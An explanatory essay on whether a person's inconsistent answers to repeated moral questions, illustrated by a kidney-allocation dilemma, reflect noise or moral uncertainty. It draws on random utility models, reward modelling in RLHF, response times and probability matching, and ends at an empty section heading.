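# Treating a Person's Inconsistent Moral Answers as Evidence of Moral Uncertainty

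## What it means when a person answers the same moral question differently

People who answer the same moral question more than once sometimes give opposite answers, even when nothing relevant has changed in between. Survey researchers have seen the same thing in answers about politics for at least 75 years. It now matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn how to behave from human judgments, and their designers must decide how to interpret a changed answer. The person may have a settled view but sometimes report it incorrectly. Or they may be only partly convinced of either answer, in which case how often they give each one could show how convinced of it they are. An AI system should act on the answer the person gives most often if their view is settled, but it might do better to hedge or ask again if they are uncertain.

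Suppose a researcher asks one person, on ten occasions, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A has waited five years, has an elderly dependant and would gain ten years of life from the transplant. Patient B has waited three years, has no dependants and would gain twenty years. The person chooses A seven times and B three times.

The respondent is fictional, but the patients come from a real experiment, which gave them a few more features. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) presented this pair and others to online participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make repeats harder to notice. On the disputed pairs, some participants always gave the same answer and others split their answers evenly, so a seven-to-three split is not unusual.

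### Eight readings of the three B answers

Research on moral judgment, surveys and AI training suggests at least eight explanations for the three B answers. Each implies something different about the person:

- Slip or inattention: the person would have chosen A all ten times, but misread the screen or clicked on the wrong patient.
- Noise around a settled preference: the person prefers A, and some random disturbance between the preference and the answer produced B three times.
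- Graded moral credence: the person believes to degree 0.7 that A should get the kidney, and to degree 0.3 that B should.
- A close call: the person finds the two claims almost equally strong, so that a passing mood can tip the choice.
- No ranking: the person cannot say that either patient has the better claim, or that the claims are equal, and picks one because the question demands it.
- A real change of mind: the person used to favour A and now, for reasons, favours B.
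- A preference formed on the spot: the person arrives without an answer and builds one each time from whichever considerations come to mind.
- No view at all: the person has no opinion on the matter and answers to be cooperative.

Much of the argument about AI is between two interpretations of a person's inconsistent moral answers. On the noise reading, the person has one settled preference, and answers that depart from it are errors, the simplest being slips. On the credence reading, how often the person gives each answer reflects how strongly they believe it.

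Slips are the easiest explanation to check, and they don't seem to account for much of the inconsistency. In one of the kidney experiments, participants had to confirm each choice or go back. Boerstler and colleagues report that they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, on the disputed pairs as well. Someone whose finger had slipped three times in ten would surely have gone back more often. Inattention is harder to rule out, since a bored participant can click through a confirmation too, but a good deal of inconsistency remains even when people pay attention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistencies persist among people rating AI outputs who pass attention checks. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who’s to Blame for Survey Instability*, found something similar in surveys about policies and candidates. Respondents who took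 longer over a question changed their answers less, but only up to about ten seconds. After that, the rate of changed answers stayed at 0.22 however long they took.

Political scientists have disagreed about the remaining explanations since 1964, when Philip Converse argued that many survey respondents have no meaningful opinion and choose almost at random. Such answers are usually called non-attitudes. Converse's critics replied that people do have stable "true attitudes" but vague survey questions measure them badly, which is a version of the noise reading. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both positions. They drew on an interview with a man called Vincent Sartori, who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. Sartori wanted more equality and thought the rich mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at people who refuse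 to work. It seems odd to say that he had no opinion or that he had a single true attitude. Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind most readily. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference.

Sartori's case does not establish the credence reading, although it makes that reading tempting. A person can feel the pull of two considerations without assigning a probability to either conclusion. Even a credence of 0.7 in A need not produce seven A answers in ten. Jenke and King show that a person who always gives the answer they think more likely to be right would choose A every time. The frequencies match the credence only if the person answers in proportion to it, which is a further assumption about behaviour.

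A person whose answers vary may see the options as nearly equal or may have no ranking of them, and the two cases can look identical from outside. Philosophers distinguish having no ranking from exact equality with the small improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but to many people it doesn't seem better. The same test works on the kidney case. If patient A would gain eleven years instead of ten, a person who had thought the claims exactly equal should now choose A every time, while a person who could not rank them may still be unable to do so.

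The test is less reliable in practice than in theory, because a person with noisy judgment might also fail to respond to one extra year. Philosophers also disagree about what it shows when someone is stuck between two options. Some say that one option is better and we don't know which, while others say that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases. Ruth Chang holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal.

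### Flip rate and minority share

Studies report inconsistency in different units, which are easy to confuse. The flip rate is the probability that a person's two answers to the same question differ. Suppose a person answers A with probability *p* and B otherwise, independently each time. The person can answer A then B, or B then A, each with probability *p*(1−*p*), so the flip rate is 2*p*(1−*p*). For *p* = 0.7, the flip rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when *p* = 0.5, where the person is equally likely to give either answer.

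The minority share is the fraction of a person's repeated answers that differ from their more common answer. Here it is three out of ten, or 0.3. The kidney studies use response stability, which is one minus the minority share, or 0.7 for this person.

| Probability of answering A | Flip rate | Minority share | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
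| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

(The table gives long-run values. In a handful of answers even a coin-tosser will usually favour one side by luck, which makes the observed minority share too small.)

One study could therefore report 42% instability and another 30% for people who behave the same way. Group averages also hide differences between people. The average flip rate is 0.25 if half the group always gives the same answer and the other half tosses coins, but it is also 0.25 if everybody answers A with a probability of about 0.85. The long-run minority share is 0.25 in the first group and about 0.15 in the second.

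Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers, which matters for spotting a change of mind. A person who chose A in the first seven sessions and B in the last three switched once. If the B answers are scattered among the A answers, the same totals can involve six switches. The first pattern looks much more like reconsideration than the second. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral reasoning and ignore the effects of fatigue or inattention. They also concede that choices alone, even over several sessions, rarely reveal which kind of change has occurred. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know the person's reasons.

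### Moral uncertainty, and whose uncertainty it is

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right that would remain if the person knew all the relevant non-moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes a similar distinction between uncertainty about fundamental moral principles and uncertainty about morally relevant empirical facts. For example, doubt about whether patient B would really live another twenty years is factual, while doubt about whether those extra years should outweigh A's longer wait is moral. Since the experimenters stipulate the facts, the remaining doubt should be mostly moral, though participants may still doubt what they are told.

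A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Philosophers use credences for moral claims as they do for claims about the weather. But Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty.

Credence is also easy to confuse with strength of preference, which is how much better one option seems to a person than the other. One person might be certain that A has a very slightly better claim than B. Another might be 0.7 confident that A has a far better claim and 0.3 confident that B does. If asked ten times, both could choose A seven times and B three times, even though only the second is morally uncertain, and about something that matters a great deal. An AI system that treated them alike would be wrong about at least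 one of them.

An AI system adds two uncertainties to the person's own, since it may be uncertain both about what the person thinks and about what is right. Work on AI training mostly concerns the system's uncertainty about people. *RewardUQ* (2026), for instance, describes models that put upper and lower bounds on the "true underlying reward", meaning the score that an output deserves by human preferences. Such bounds narrow as data accumulate, but collecting more of a person's answers would not make the person any less torn. If someone answers A seven times out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of answering A runs from 0.35 to 0.93. With seven hundred A answers out of a thousand, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.67 to 0.73.

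An AI system can have very good information about someone who is deeply unsure, or almost none about someone who is completely sure but has answered only once. Even if the system knew the person's view perfectly, it still might not know whether the person is right. Its judgment on that would depend on its own credences about morality, if it has any, and asking one person repeatedly will not settle those credences.

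### One person's inconsistency and disagreement between people

A seven-to-three split can also come from ten people who answer once each. Seven may be certain of A and three certain of B, or all ten may be torn between the two. Most datasets of moral preferences record only one answer per person, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

The kidney experiment can separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person because its participants answered the same question repeatedly. Patient A received 52.9% of all choices on the pair described above, but Boerstler and colleagues found an average response stability of 86.4% on that pair. If everyone had chosen by coin toss, average stability would have been around 60%. Most of the near-even split therefore came from disagreement between participants, and a smaller part came from participants changing their own answers.

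### How AI systems learn from human comparisons

Developers commonly train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people called annotators compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict these picks and to give each output a score. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high scores. Annotators seldom see the same pair twice.

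The standard reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes observed preferences as "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths. If a reward model learned only from the ten kidney answers, it would score A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. This difference would be the same whether the person was careless, torn, nearly indifferent or without a view.

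How the developers should treat the three B answers depends on the explanation. If the answers are noise, the developers should correct them. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on unreliable feedback, takes this approach. It treats recorded feedback as something that may differ from a true underlying preference, at a rate that varies by item, and aims to recover that preference. In the kidney case, that would mean recording A for all ten answers. If the split instead reflects the person's credences, the same correction would erase the only evidence that they had doubts. If the person changed their mind, the later answers should count for more. If the person has no view, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding the answers or giving them less weight.

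They are more accepting of preferences formed on the spot. They hold that an annotator who picks one output in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that the usual statistical models cannot distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference, or from one who reacts to the order in which the outputs appear.

A person facing a near-tie hardly minds which option wins, but in the kidney case the two patients mind very much, as Boerstler and colleagues observe. A system that assists with such decisions would need to represent the person's indifference instead of choosing for them without saying so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cautious behaviour or human review when preferences are uncertain and safety is at stake, but a system can follow that advice only if it still represents the uncertainty after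 training. *CleanRM*'s example of feedback that varies is a choice between a practical answer and an empathetic one, which "can both be reasonable". It is hard to see why a person who goes back and forth between them must be making an error about one.

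## Random utility models and what choice frequencies can identify

Economists and psychologists usually describe varying choices with a random utility model. Utility is a number that represents how good an option seems to a person. In these models it has a random part, and on each occasion the person chooses the option with the higher utility. Such a model can reproduce seven A answers and three B answers, but several different models do so equally well, and only some of them imply that the person has one settled preference.

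### A fixed preference with noise added

The mathematics of random utility models goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927 by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He started from the fact that an observer gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. His examples were lifted weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting, though he also planned to apply the method to opinions on disputed public issues. He supposed that a sample of handwriting makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, that these impressions form a bell curve around the most common one, and that the observer picks whichever sample seems better at that moment.

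In modern notation, let u(A) and u(B) be the person's usual utilities for the two patients, and let ε be a random disturbance to the difference between them. The person chooses A when

u(A) − u(B) + ε > 0.

The person chooses A whenever the disturbance ε is greater than −*g*, where *g* is the gap u(A) − u(B). If positive and negative disturbances of the same size are equally likely, ε is as likely to be greater than −*g* as it is to be less than *g*. So the probability of choosing A is F(*g*), where F(*x*) is the probability that ε is less than *x*.

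The shape of F depends on the noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the probability of A is Φ(*g*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A 70% share for A then implies a gap of about 0.52σ. Thurstone's simplest version gives each option its own independent normal noise, with the same standard deviation for both. The difference between the two impressions then has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one, so a 70% share implies a gap between the patients of about 0.74 times a single option's standard deviation.

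In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce arrived at almost the same curve by another route. Under Luce's choice rule every option has a positive value *v*, and the person chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the total:

P(A) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

If v(A) is *e* raised to the power u(A), and likewise for B, this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. Logistic noise, which has a bell-shaped distribution with slightly heavier tails than the normal, produces the same formula. In the kidney case, the two values are in the ratio 7 to 3, which again gives a gap of about 0.85.

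The economist Daniel McFadden made these ideas usable outside the laboratory. He recalls in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to devise a practical method for analysing choices between distinct alternatives. Utility in such a model depends on measurable attributes, such as cost, and the researcher estimates each attribute's weight from people's choices. Applied to kidneys, the method would estimate how many years of extra life count as much as one more year of waiting.

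The gap determines the flip rate. The table assumes logistic noise and measures the gap in units of that noise.

| Gap | Probability of answering A | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Flips become more frequent as the gap shrinks because a small disturbance can reverse a small gap but not a large one. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) review more than a century of evidence for this pattern, which they call the strength-of-preference effect. The evidence ranges from judgments of line length and brightness to choices between gambles. On this account, a person's inconsistency is informative because it is concentrated on the questions where the options seem closest.

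### A utility function that changes between occasions

The additive-noise model gives the person one underlying ranking and treats departures from it as noise. In 1960 H. D. Block and Marschak considered a model in which the person draws a whole ranking from a fixed distribution before each choice and follows it without error. *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) develops this idea for gambles, replacing the ranking with a utility function. When the functions differ only in some weight, such as how much the person dislikes risk, economists call this a random-parameter model.

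The same mathematics can describe a population whose members have different but fixed preferences. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, explains how it applies to one individual, who first perceives the preference of the moment and then makes a rational choice. In the kidney case, suppose that on seven occasions in ten the long wait and the elderly dependant matter most to the person, and A seems clearly better. On the other three, the extra years of life matter most and B seems clearly better, so neither choosing A on the seven nor choosing B on the three is a mistake.

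Suppose Ana has a fixed utility gap of about 0.85 in favour of A, with logistic noise, so she chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.85)), or 0.7. Ben has no noise, but each time he answers, he has a 0.7 probability of adopting a utility function that favours A and a 0.3 probability of adopting one that favours B. If the draws are independent, any particular sequence with *k* A answers out of *n* has probability 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(*n*−*k*) for both of them. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore always 1, so repeating the question can't distinguish them, however many times it is asked.

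Answer frequencies on a single question therefore cannot distinguish the noise reading from the credence reading. Ana is a pure case of the noise reading. Ben is closer to the credence reading but does not quite fit it, because 0.7 is how often he answers from one standpoint, which need not equal his degree of belief.

Even the conclusion that both of them prefer A on balance requires an assumption about the noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) set out the general result, which specialists already knew, that choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options if the noise averages zero but can have any shape. The frequency shows how often the utility difference favours A, but not by how much. Suppose Ben's utility difference is 1 in A's favour on seven occasions and 4 in B's favour on three. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5, which favours B.

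Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer give an example in which a person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 units. The utility of an amount *z* is *z* to the power α, and α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 between occasions. The person takes the safe option whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. Yet the gamble's average utility is higher by about 0.05, because the person's preference for the gamble, when they have it, is stronger on average than their preference for the safe option at other times. An economist who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the safe option has the higher average utility.

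However, the example's result depends on how the utility functions are scaled. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of the choices it implies. If each function is rescaled so that winning 20 units always has a utility of 1, the person's choices stay the same, but the average difference now favours the safe option by about 0.05. An average over several utility functions is meaningful only if there is a reason to treat their units as equal. Weighing a person's competing moral views raises the same problem.

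If the noise around a fixed utility difference is symmetric, as in the normal and logistic versions of the model, the answer a person gives most often is always the one they prefer. Symmetry is a convenient assumption, but it can't be verified by repeating the question.

### Strength of preference and the size of the noise

The logistic formula above expresses the gap in units of noise. With a noise scale *s*, the probability of answering A is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*s*)), so it depends only on the ratio *g*/*s*. A gap of 0.85 with a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 8.5 with a noise scale of 10 give the same 70% share of A answers and the same flip rate of 0.42.

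A nurse who thinks A has a much stronger claim but answers at the end of a night shift could have the same record as a well-rested colleague who thinks A's claim is barely stronger. A flip rate alone therefore doesn't show how strong a preference is, and neither does a Bradley–Terry score computed from it.

Thurstone avoided the problem by using the scatter as the unit of measurement. But in a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he warned that differences people notice equally often are "not always equal, not even psychologically". An ambiguous specimen produces more scattered impressions than a clear one. Two pairs could therefore have the same flip rate even though one contains a small difference between clear options and the other a large difference between ambiguous ones.

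If the noise is the same for every question a person answers, as researchers often assume, flip rates rank the person's gaps from small to large. That assumption is doubtful for moral questions, because an unfamiliar dilemma might well scatter a person's answers more than a familiar one. It can also change a study's conclusions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer cite a study by Buschena and Zilberman in which one dataset favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when the noise was assumed to be constant, but gave them no advantage once the noise could vary.

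### Answers to several questions

A set of related questions might distinguish Ana from Ben even if repeating one question many times cannot. The table compares their predicted behaviour, assuming that Ana's disturbances are independent and that Ben keeps the same standpoint for a whole session.

| Observation | Ana: fixed preference with noise | Ben: two opposed standpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A answers on the original pair | 0.70 | 0.70 |
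| Chance that two similar pairs in one session get answers favouring different principles | 0.42 | 0 |
| Flip rate after every utility difference doubles | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Share for B after a near-copy of A joins the choice | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Comparing answers to similar pairs tests whether a person's flips are correlated. Suppose a second pair also sets a longer wait against more years of life, and the person answers both pairs in one sitting. Ana's errors on the two pairs are independent, so she will often favour the longer wait in one answer and the extra years in the other. Ben will favour the same consideration in both answers because he answers them from the same standpoint.

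Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that different distributions of rankings can produce the same choice frequencies, which is a formal reason to look at answers given together. Suppose one person ranks four patients A, B, C, D half the time and B, A, D, C the other half. Another ranks them A, B, D, C half the time and B, A, C, D the other half. Whichever patients a researcher offers, the two people choose any given patient with the same frequency. But the first person favours C over D exactly when they favour A over B, while the second favours C over D exactly when they favour B over A. Only answers from the same occasion can reveal this difference. Lin similarly proved that, for certain preferences over gambles with three prizes, separate frequencies do not determine the distribution of preferences, but joint frequencies across three pairs do.

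Gul and Pesendorfer proved that choice frequencies from separate questions are enough to determine the distribution of utility functions uniquely if the options are gambles and every utility function obeys expected utility theory. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof, which compares one gamble with slight variations of it in every direction. How often the person keeps the original gives the probability that some weighted sum of their utilities falls below a threshold. Together, the probabilities for all weights and thresholds determine the distribution.

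That proof requires a great many different questions, and repeating one question more often does not replace them. The result also depends heavily on the theory of preference. Lin found that uniqueness holds under one standard model of disappointment aversion, but fails under another close relative of expected utility when there are four or more prizes. A more serious problem here is that the theorem assumes every choice maximises some utility function. It can recover Ben's two standpoints only because this assumption excludes Ana's case from the start.

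Correlated flips can also mislead. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) concerns models in which the amount of noise varies, so good decisions tend to occur together and so do mistakes. Suppose Ana is alert and errs 10% of the time in half her sessions, but is exhausted and answers at random in the other half. Her overall error rate is still 30%, but she gets both of two questions wrong 13% of the time, compared with 9% if her errors were independent.

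A longer session would help to distinguish exhaustion from a change of standpoint. An exhausted Ana splits her answers evenly, whereas in some sessions Ben favours the extra years in every answer. Random answers would rarely all agree over ten pairs, but this agreement would still not establish moral uncertainty, since a passing mood could push all ten answers the same way.

Adding a near-copy of patient A gives a different kind of test. Luce's rule gives the two A-like patients a value of 7 each and B a value of 3, so B's share falls from 30% to 3/17, or about 18%. But Ben still chooses B 30% of the time, whenever the extra years matter most to him. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) makes the same point with buses. If people split evenly between a red bus and a blue bus, and also between red buses from two makers, Luce's rule implies that two thirds will choose a red bus when all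 three are on offer, even though nobody has come to like red more.

A share near 18% would count against Ben's model, but a share near 30% would not rule out noise, because a disturbance in how the person sees long waits would affect both A-like patients at once.

### Changes in stakes

If noise stays the same while the utility gap between the options grows, flips should become rarer. Doubling Ana's gap squares her odds of choosing A, from 7/3 to 49/9, so her probability of choosing A rises to about 0.84 and her flip rate falls to 0.26. Doubling the utility differences in both of Ben's standpoints doesn't change his flip rate, because each standpoint still favours the same patient. A flip rate that stays level as the stakes rise would therefore be some evidence for changing standpoints, and for the credence reading if the standpoints are moral views.

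Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues tried something similar with money. Their participants saw 37 pairs of gambles, plus a version of each pair with all the payoffs halved, and could choose either gamble or let a coin decide. They chose the coin more often when the payoffs were halved. A changing attitude to risk would not explain this on its own, because with the power utilities of the example above, halving every payoff does not change the ranking of the gambles.

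The result fits the idea that lower stakes bring people closer to indifference. It is less direct evidence about flips, because asking for a coin toss differs from giving inconsistent answers. The argument from stakes also depends on the noise staying constant. If doubling the stakes also doubles the noise, Ana's flip rate remains at 0.42 and she again looks like Ben. The argument is also harder to apply to hypothetical dilemmas, because the participant has nothing at stake whichever numbers appear on the screen.

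### Response times

People usually make easy choices faster than hard ones, so researchers can use response times to learn about the size of a utility difference as well as its direction. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer assume only that a larger difference on a given occasion, in either direction, produces a faster answer. They make no assumption about the shape of the noise or about exactly how speed depends on the difference.

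Let *p* be the overall share of A answers. Let a(*t*) be the fraction of A answers that the person gives within *t* seconds, and b(*t*) the same fraction for B answers. The data reveal a preference for A if

(1 − *p*) × b(*t*) ≤ *p* × a(*t*) for every *t*.

In other words, by any given deadline, the person must have given at least as many A answers as B answers. The A answers that arrive before a deadline come from occasions when the difference in A's favour exceeded some threshold, and the B answers come from occasions when the difference in B's favour exceeded the same threshold. If there are at least as many A answers as B answers at every deadline, then differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B, so the average difference cannot favour B.

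Suppose the person with seven A answers in ten gives 60% of their B answers, but only 20% of their A answers, within five seconds. Early B answers then make up 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, of all their answers, and early A answers make up 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, so the condition fails. The person may be slightly in favour of A most of the time and strongly in favour of B the rest, in which case the majority answer would be a poor guide.

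The condition is not too strict. It always identifies the option with the higher utility if the data come from a model with symmetric noise, such as the normal or logistic model. For those two models, this holds even if response times also vary for independent reasons, such as how quickly a person presses the button.

Response times can help identify which option a person prefers on average, but not why their answers vary. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that, for a single pair of options, any pattern of choices and response times fits some model of the kind they study. The random part of that model could be misperception or a real change in what the person cares about.

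Response times could still help distinguish a near-tie from a conflict between strong views. A person facing a near-tie should be slow whichever answer they give, while someone like Ben, with two strong and opposed standpoints, should often be quick either way. Response times are weak evidence in surveys, though. The quickest respondents in Jenke and King's study were the least consistent, probably because many of them were not paying attention.

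### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how one process could generate both the flips and the response times. In this model, a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. A running total starts at zero, between an upper barrier for A and a lower barrier for B. It drifts steadily towards the better option, but random fluctuations also push it up and down. The person chooses the option whose barrier the total reaches first, and the response time is how long that takes.

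Let *m* be the drift towards A and *h* the distance from zero to each barrier, and set the size of the fluctuations to 1. Then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*mh*)).

This is the logistic formula again, with 2*mh* as the gap. A flip occurs when fluctuations carry the total to the wrong barrier, which happens more often when the drift is weak or the barriers are close.

In this model, response times can distinguish people whose choice frequencies are identical. Someone with a drift of 0.42 and barriers at a distance of 1 chooses A 70% of the time. So does someone with half the drift and barriers twice as far away, who has weaker evidence but waits for more of it. The standard formula for the average decision time, (*h*/*m*) × (2P(A) − 1), gives 0.94 time units for the first person and 3.8 for the second, four times as long. Response times don't remove all the confounding, because multiplying the drift,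 the barriers and the fluctuations by the same number leaves every choice and every response time unchanged.

In a common refinement, the barriers move closer together over time, so the person settles for less evidence the longer they deliberate. This seems sensible, since a person who is still undecided after a long time is probably facing a near-tie. Late answers are therefore closer to chance, and the less frequent answer tends to be slower. With fixed or closing barriers, the response-time condition correctly identifies the option that the drift favours.

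We can't tell from the model whether a person is uncertain about morality. If the drift is always towards A and only the fluctuations flip the answer, this is a version of the noise reading. If the drift is towards A on some days and B on others, the person resembles Ben. Even a constant drift may describe someone who draws on different memories and considerations each time, which some would call constructing a preference rather than making an error.

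### Preferences, errors and assumptions

Random utility models assume that people choose what seems best to them at the time. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an AI system could learn without such an assumption. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes a person's actions and infers a reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants. They divided a person into this reward function and a "planner", the process, including any biases, that turns wants into actions.

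To rule out a shortage of data as the cause, they suppose that the system is given what the person would do in every situation. It still cannot infer what the person wants, because every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. This is because, for any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. The seven-to-three split could come from someone who prefers A and errs three times in ten, someone who prefers B and errs seven times in ten, or someone who has no preference but a habit of choosing A 70% of the time.

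Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the system rule out that the person favours B, though nobody would normally suspect this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. A few extra instructions turn a program for a person who wants something and pursues it fairly sensibly into one for a person who wants the exact opposite and pursues it perversely, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

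Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as the claim that the person wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account would be longer, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Their results about simplicity also depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language. The basic impossibility result doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

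They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it cannot get these from behaviour alone. The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which says that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, as in Luce's rule. This rules out the person who prefers B and errs seven times in ten, because under the rule people choose the higher-valued option more often.

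Assuming noisy rationality leads to wrong inferences when people make systematic errors. Suppose a participant always picks the patient on the left, and patient A is on the left seven times out of ten. A system that assumed noisy rationality would infer a preference for A with a gap of 0.85, though the person has shown no sign of one. Shuffling the positions evenly would remove this error, but the researcher has to anticipate it.

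The other methods rely on assumptions too. Response times are informative if strong preferences produce fast answers. Correlated flips are informative if a standpoint lasts through a session and moods do not produce the same pattern. Changes in stakes are informative if the noise stays constant. These assumptions are weaker than a complete theory of human error, and researchers can check some of them in settings with a known right answer, such as judging which of two lines is longer. It is less clear whether they hold for moral questions.

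A system could also look at how a person reaches an answer. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls against Bob rather than folding. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, so an observer can tell what she wants only from the reasoning behind it.

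One could read a computer program's code, provided its variables mean what their names suggest. The nearest equivalent for a person is to ask for their reasons, but people's accounts of their own values also change, sometimes just because the questions are in a different order.

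## When the frequency of an answer equals a degree of belief

The credence reading needs a rule for how a person's credences, which are states of mind, produce their answers. Suppose a person believes to degree 0.7 that patient A should get the kidney and to degree 0.3 that patient B should. Depending on the rule, they might answer A seven times in ten, every time or never.

### Four rules for answering

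Let the person be torn between two moral views. On the first, in which they have a credence of 0.7, A's long wait and elderly dependant matter most. On the second, B's extra years of life do. Philosophers use the word choiceworthiness for how strongly a moral view recommends an option. Say that the first view puts A ahead by 1 unit of choiceworthiness, and the second puts B ahead by 1, 2 or 4 units. (This assumes that the two views share a unit, which is as questionable here as it was for a person whose utility function changes between occasions.)

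The person could report whichever view seems more likely to be right. They would then answer A every time, whether their credence in A was 0.51 or 0.99. Or they could pick a view at random, with probability equal to their credence in it, and give that view's answer, so they would answer B 30% of the time.

A more cautious person might weight each view's verdict by their credence in it and choose the patient with the higher expected choiceworthiness. If the second view puts B ahead by 2 units, A's expected lead is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.1, and the person always answers A. If it puts B ahead by 4 units, A's expected lead is −0.5, and the person always answers B, while still thinking it more likely that A should get the kidney. Finally, the person could make this calculation with some random noise. The table uses logistic noise with a scale of half a unit and shows the probability of answering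 A, with the flip rate in brackets.

| Rule | B ahead by 1 on the second view | B ahead by 2 | B ahead by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the likelier view | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) |
| Sample one view | 0.70 (0.42) | 0.70 (0.42) | 0.70 (0.42) |
| Highest expected choiceworthiness | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 0 (0) |
| The same with noise | 0.69 (0.43) | 0.55 (0.50) | 0.27 (0.39) |

Only sampling makes the frequency equal the credence regardless of the stakes. The noisy rule comes very close when the stakes are equal, but only because of the noise scale it happens to use. With a full unit of noise, the share of A answers would be 0.60.

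The exact form of the credence reading therefore depends on people doing something like sampling when they answer moral questions. The main evidence that people sample comes from bets, factual guesses and learning tasks, not moral questions.

### Probability matching

In a typical experiment on probability matching, a person repeatedly predicts which of two levers will pay out, and one of them pays out 70% of the time. Someone who always chose that lever would be right 70% of the time. Many people instead choose it on about 70% of trials, which makes them right only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A person who based each prediction on a single draw from their beliefs would behave this way.

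People also vary their choices for other reasons. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 people bet on the number of a ball drawn from a cage of balls numbered 1 to 20. In one question, they could bet that the number would be 14 or lower, or 15 or higher. A winning bet paid $25 and a losing one $5. Participants made the same choice twenty times on one screen, knowing that at most one of the twenty would count for payment. The first bet is better, with an expected payment of $19 rather than $11. Yet nearly 70% of participants mixed their bets in at least one question of this kind.

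Agranov and colleagues tested whether people mixed because they thought a run of low numbers made a high one due. They ran a version in which a single ball decided all twenty bets, and people mixed just as much. Participants also had little reason to be unsure which bet was better, since they knew how many balls would win each one. Most said afterwards that they had varied their choices on purpose. The habit also carried over between tasks, with 52% mixing in all four kinds of task, which included games against other people, and 17% in none. This looks more like a preference for spreading bets than like drawing each choice from one's beliefs.

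When participants instead made the choices one at a time, and learned after each whether it was the one that counted, the share who mixed on these questions fell to about 40%. The kidney experiments are more like this version, because participants see the repeated questions separately and may not notice the repetition. Deliberate mixing is probably less common there, but some participants may still do it.

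### Answering from one sample

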